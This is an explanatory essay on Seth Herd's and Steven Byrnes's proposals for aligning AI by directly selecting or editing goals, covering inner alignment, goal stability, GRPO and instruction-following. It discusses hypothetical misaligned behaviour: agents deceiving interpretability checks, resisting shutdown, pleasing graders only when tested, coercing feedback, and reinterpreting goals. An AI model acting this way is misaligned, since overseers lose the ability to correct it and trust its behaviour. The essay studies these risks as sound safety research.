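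Herd excludes constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. The principles are in plain language and rely on the model's existing understanding of words like "harmful". But the model uses them to judge its answers, and those judgments serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The goals it learns may therefore differ from those the principles describe.

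One commenter doubted that the distinction was so clear, because training a language model on human approval may mostly pick out concepts it already has. In that case, reward also selects goals from learned knowledge. Herd replied, "I think you're right." He added that goals selected this way would be badly specified, something like doing what people approve of in these contexts, and that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name for his method. His method still differs in that engineers know which concept they are choosing and can inspect it first. This is a real advantage, but its size depends on how well they can inspect the concept.

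Another exchange raises a problem for the language model version. A commenter compared the approach to raising children, who learn that hitting is bad because their mother says so. Herd answered that parents only suggest goals. They can't directly attach a strongly negative value to hitting in a child's brain, as an engineer could in an AI. By this standard, a written goal is also a suggestion. An agent follows the goal at the top of its prompt because earlier training taught it to follow instructions, and much of that training uses rewards. Herd's second procedure therefore depends on the kind of training he hoped to avoid relying on.

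### Is the inner alignment problem gone?

Researchers divide alignment into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that goal rather than another that earned the same rewards. For example, an agent rewarded for finding diamonds might come to want anything that sparkles. Herd wrote that if goals are selected from learned knowledge, the worry about inner alignment "is gone", and Wentworth made the same claim for his own method. Both agreed that the outer problem remains.

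The claim is true of one cause of failure. If engineers set the goal directly, the system can't end up with the wrong goal by drawing the wrong lesson from its rewards. Whether it then pursues the goal depends on how it makes decisions, and commenters on Wentworth's post questioned this at length.

One commenter argued that a powerful AI might have no general search to redirect. No computer can compare 10^100 plans, so a real system might compare ten, or a million, and most of its skill would lie in coming up with those plans. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible couldn't just swap the goal, because its shortcuts for judging positions and its precomputed endgames are all designed for winning.

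Wentworth replied that many shortcuts come from the environment and would serve any goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. He also pointed to a colleague whose job had included designing an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. People can evidently apply the same planning ability to very different goals. The first commenter eventually accepted that an AI could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

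Byrnes's plan avoids part of this dispute, because engineers would build the critic and know where it is. But an edited critic can only choose among the plans it receives, and an actor trained to find ways to make money will mostly keep proposing them. As in the heroin example, an agent that never thinks of a plan's victims will approve the plan however much it values them. The edited critic should gradually retrain the actor, but this requires further learning, which can also change the critic.

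Engineers who select a concept by reading an agent's internal activity also have to trust what they read, and an agent that already has its own goals has a reason to deceive them. Herd acknowledges that the approach is vulnerable to this if the interpretability tools aren't good enough. He proposes making the edit while the agent is below human level and isolated, so that engineers can try again if the first attempt fails.

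The claim is weakest for language model agents. Even if the written goal is exactly what the developers intended, the underlying model may have picked up aims in training that nobody wrote down. Herd's 2026 account allows for this, since he now describes alignment as a property of the whole system, with the underlying model's alignment as an important part.

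## Does the idea hold for agents that keep learning, and for today's AI?

Setting an agent's goal directly only helps if the goal doesn't change afterward. At the end of *Steering subsystems*, Herd left open whether the goal would stay the same in a network that keeps learning. He had described this problem six months earlier in *The alignment stability problem* (March 2023).

### Why one goal may be more stable than many

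An intelligent agent that plans toward outcomes has a reason to protect its goals. If it wants diamonds, it can predict that it would make fewer of them if it came to want rubies instead, so it will try to prevent that change. Researchers call goals that survive an agent's own reflection "reflectively stable." Herd thinks this protection works well when the agent has a single coherent goal.

An agent with several goals may have to give up part of one to protect another. Suppose an AI values both people's freedom and their safety, and has to decide what to do about a dangerous sport. It might settle on a rule that safety always comes first, then protect that rule as firmly as the other agent protects its wish for diamonds. Herd thought that a system with many goals could well end up with only one as it reflected on and modified itself.

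Reflection also protects a goal only as the agent currently understands it. In a neural network, a concept such as freedom is a pattern spread over many connections, and further learning can shift it without the agent deciding to change anything. Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that the strongest values in a network would keep others from displacing them. Herd thought this argument was strong for sudden changes but not for slow drift over years, and it offered little protection to weaker values.

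Humans are Herd's best evidence that a mind can keep many values over time. People who gain or lose a religion, for example, usually still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. A commenter replied that someone might stop wanting to help after five hours of sleep instead of eight. Herd agreed, and mentioned a friend who divorced after treatment for sleep apnea because he was no longer the sad and angry person who had got married. Herd also suspected that human values last partly because rewards, such as the dopamine people release when they make someone else happy, keep supporting them.

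An AI with an edited critic might have no such support. Take the agent from Byrnes's plan, after engineers have given human flourishing a value of 10 and left money at 0.9. Suppose its reward function gives nothing for flourishing. Whenever the agent thinks about flourishing and nothing rewarding follows, the prediction error is

0 + 0 − 10 = −10

If the critic corrects a tenth of its error each time, the value falls to 9, then to 8.1, and after 23 such thoughts it is below the value of money. For the edit to last, the engineers would also have to stop or restrict the critic's learning.

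### Freezing an agent's desires

Byrnes examined that option in 2025 and became more pessimistic about his own plan. He separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes someone's beliefs but not their desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. An AGI has to keep learning about the world to get anything important done, but engineers could freeze all or most of its desires. Byrnes thinks it would remain very capable because it could work out what to do by planning.

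If the desires keep changing, they increasingly match the reward function, including its mistakes. An agent whose reward depends on human feedback might force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families. If the engineers freeze the desires, they avoid some of this problem, but the desires stay attached to concepts that keep changing.

For example, an agent that values human flourishing might consider talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of the faith. Some of what it associates with flourishing counts in favor of this and some counts against it. A person would think it over and keep checking how each possibility felt, and those feelings come partly from built-in social instincts that the AGI wouldn't have. Byrnes suggests that the AGI might form a preference more or less at random, or replace its confused concept with new ones that had no value attached, and so become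 indifferent.

He thinks this problem is easy to underestimate, because "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they are asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept always appears to fit. But an AGI would have only the associations it had learned.

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes gave this clash with continuous learning as a main concern about editing desires. He was also uneasy about building a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His alternative is to write something like human social instincts into the reward function, but he worries that these may produce decent behavior only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody has too much power. He judged that both approaches had "severe issues", perhaps unsolvable, and he had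 no better idea. In 2023, Herd had called Byrnes's editing plan more concrete and straightforward than any other way of training human values into a reinforcement learning agent. That may still be true, although Byrnes now doubts that the plan can work.

Some commenters thought Byrnes was too pessimistic because language models already handle unfamiliar moral questions well. One guessed that after a day's thought, Byrnes would agree more with Claude Opus 4 than with most people about a possible future. Another argued that people get much of their morality from culture, which an AI can learn from text. As evidence of culture's influence, this commenter said that almost nobody objected to slavery for most of history. Byrnes answered that language models are basically fine as people use them today because they learned by imitating humans, but he expects later AI to rely on imitation much less.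 He also said he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly.

Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that when a language model does something skillful, it is almost always because a human would have done the same in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would do it as part of a plan to get something it wanted. His criticism of frozen desires therefore applies most directly to brain-like AGI, which nobody has built yet, while the difficulty with language models is finding anything to edit.

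### Do language models have a critic?

In 2023, Herd called critics "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning, quoting a team of specialists. His examples included DeepMind's game-playing programs and the training of ChatGPT. He added that he would love to be corrected if some important problems didn't need a critic.

A counterexample appeared about five months later. In its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains a language model without a critic. It used the same method for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the average score replaces the critic's estimate:

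Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here rᵢ is the score of one answer, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training encourages an answer if its advantage is positive and discourages it if negative, with a strength that depends on the advantage's size. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets only about +0.58, because success on that question was less surprising. A critic would make a similar adjustment by predicting the model's chance of success.

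DeepSeek dropped the critic mainly to save memory and computing power. Herd had thought a critic added little overhead, since it is usually a second output of the actor's network. For language models, though, it is often a separate network about as large as the model itself. GRPO works well when a model can attempt the same problem many times and something can score each attempt. A critic may still be useful for long tasks that take a lot of time or computing power to repeat. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish too little about how they train their leading models for outsiders to know whether they use a critic.

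Even developers who train a language model with a critic normally leave the critic out of the finished product, so the actor alone chooses each word. In Herd's classification this is habit, the arrangement he hesitated to call steering. His 2023 post opens by saying that language models have no steering subsystem. For these models, his proposal depends on the written goal and on scaffolding, the software that developers put around the model.

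That software turned out to be simpler than he expected. A commenter on his 2024 post predicted that companies would prefer a single model using tools to a complex system of several agents, because it would be cheaper. Herd replied that he also had a single agent in mind, but with added systems for memory and for staying on task. He thought these would be the cheapest way to fill the gaps in a language model's abilities.

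Early events fit the commenter's view better. In *My research agenda and work*, Herd conceded that his early predictions about scaffolding were "largely wrong about speed and ordering". Systems such as AutoGPT, which gave a language model a memory and prompted it to plan, did not quickly become useful. Developers got further by training models to reason at length, a step Herd had also predicted.

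Some scaffolding has since come back in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep lists of plans and subgoals and put the current goal back into the prompt at intervals. Herd also counts their automatic modes as a minimal version of the review he proposed, in which something checks an action before the agent takes it. Developers can read and change a list of goals far more easily than the connections in a critic. But the model still has to act on the list, and its training may have given it other aims.

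### Pleasing the grader

One such aim might be to please the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's answers during training. Graders usually reward a model for doing what users ask, so a model that aims to follow instructions and one that aims for high scores would behave the same way most of the time. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), Herd includes a list by alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen of goals that a model might pick up from training in instruction-following. One is for the person who gave an instruction to believe that the model followed it. Gillen considers each goal on the list implausible by itself, but thinks that together they show how many different goals could fit the training data.

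An agent that mainly wants to please its grader would be a problem for a plan that relies on a stated goal. Suppose developers put "let this team shut you down" at the top of the agent's instructions. The agent will obey whenever it expects the grader to reward obedience, which probably includes every test the developers run. The developers could then wrongly conclude that the written goal controlled its behavior. Herd's review by fresh copies of the model might not catch this, because the copies have had the same training.

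Herd has a related worry about reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose training pushes them fairly strongly toward producing correct answers. He thinks this goal is not closely aligned with human interests. Developers rely on this training to make models better at hard tasks, so they can't easily give it up.

### Herd's turn to instruction-following

By 2024, Herd had largely stopped looking for a goal that would stay stable by itself. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he argued that developers would probably make following instructions the central goal of the first AGIs, which would let them avoid specifying human values precisely enough to last.

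A note he added to *The alignment stability problem* that September connects this to the earlier question. He had not returned to the problem of keeping many values stable, had found nobody else who had solved it, and doubted that anyone would without superintelligent help. If an AI follows instructions, people can watch for changes in its goals and correct them. He acknowledged that building AIs to follow instructions creates another severe problem, because rival humans would each control an AGI that could improve itself.

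There are also difficulties with obedience itself, which he worked through in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*. An agent trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent the next one. If its task is to fetch coffee, it can't finish if someone switches it off or sends it to do something else. Developers could make future instructions more important than the current task, but an agent that has been shut down can't follow future instructions either, so it would still have a reason to resist shutdown. Herd's answer is a ranked list:

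1. Shut down if told to.
2. Stay open to new instructions.
3. Carry out the current one.

He said this felt uncomfortably like a "clumsy hack", but that developers might try it because language models already handle ranked goals fairly well. Jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its restrictions, could still defeat it. A model with more training in obedience might be more willing to obey someone with no right to give it orders.

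His other worry was that developers train a model to do several things at once, such as predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. If obedience were the only target, Herd would expect a model that reflected on its goals to settle on obedience. He finds the outcome much harder to predict when training mixes several targets. Changing the target to obedience was supposed to avoid the problem of keeping many goals stable, but ordinary training brings that problem back.

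### What happens when a model asks why?

Herd explored that problem in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, using an imaginary agent called SuperClaude that is helpful, honest and good at long tasks. While evaluating a product, SuperClaude finishes sorting the customer reviews and asks itself why it was sorting them. It answers that the user wanted to know whether the product was good. Usually it would stop there and report its results, but the same habit of checking could lead it to ask why it does what users want.

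SuperClaude might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions. Or it might decide that it just acts on whatever text came earlier in its context, and that it can supply that text itself, without humans. Herd thinks training wouldn't reliably prevent this. As the model stops changing goals mid-task, training penalizes it for this less often, so it may learn only enough resistance for the situations that came up in training. An agent with a lasting memory might need to reach a bad conclusion only once, because it could remember that conclusion afterward.

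Herd once hoped that this kind of reflection would help. He thought an agent that noticed its goals competing would see that it could lose some of them, and might lock in the goals its developers had given it. He now thinks this is unlikely by default, because an agent has good reason to examine which goals are really its own before locking any in.

Herd thinks a kind child usually grows into a kind adult because the brain keeps rewarding empathy and social approval as the child learns. Language models have nothing like Byrnes's Steering Subsystem to do this, and Herd regards what we call their values as closer to habits. He had considered language model agents the easiest plausible kind of AGI to align, partly because developers could state the agents' goals in words. Without such a reward system, though, those agents are freer than a human to reinterpret the words.

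There is still little evidence about what long reasoning does to a model's goals, and Herd found no experiment that tested it directly. The closest one, from 2024, tested whether models of GPT-4's generation moved sensibly between larger goals and their subgoals. He also cites reports of GPT-4o claiming, in long conversations, to be conscious and to want to survive. These reports show that a model's stated aims can change during a conversation, but not that reasoning caused the change.

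### Learning on the job

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026), Herd and several co-authors extended the argument to agents that learn after release. They point out that developers can choose what a model learns from during training, but have much less control once it learns from its work. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent that learns from negotiating might similarly become more manipulative. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusions about its goals could spread to the rest.

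The co-authors would prefer agents to store what they learn as readable text, with a limit on how far an agent can move from the version its developers tested. Someone could then spot a worrying change and remove it. But an agent could also easily copy readable files to start new agents with the same goals. For agents whose networks do change, the co-authors suggest a little training in good character each day before the agent goes back to work.

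Developers may still have some time to work on this. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested whether leading models improve with experience in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. It found that agents often read too much into what they had just observed. An agent that learns this badly is less useful, but it could also draw the wrong lesson about its goals.

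Herd has kept much of his 2023 view of where AI is going. In *My research agenda and work*, he gives a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be a language model with better memory, planning and awareness of its own errors. He hopes that written goals, reviews of plans and other safeguards might together keep a slightly superhuman system aligned long enough to help with alignment research.

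Herd's expectations about reinforcement learning have changed more. He still writes in his LessWrong profile that a set of alignment methods could "mostly or entirely avoid" reinforcement learning. But in June 2026 he predicted that developers would align the first AI capable of takeover in much the same way as current models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, plus modest additions.
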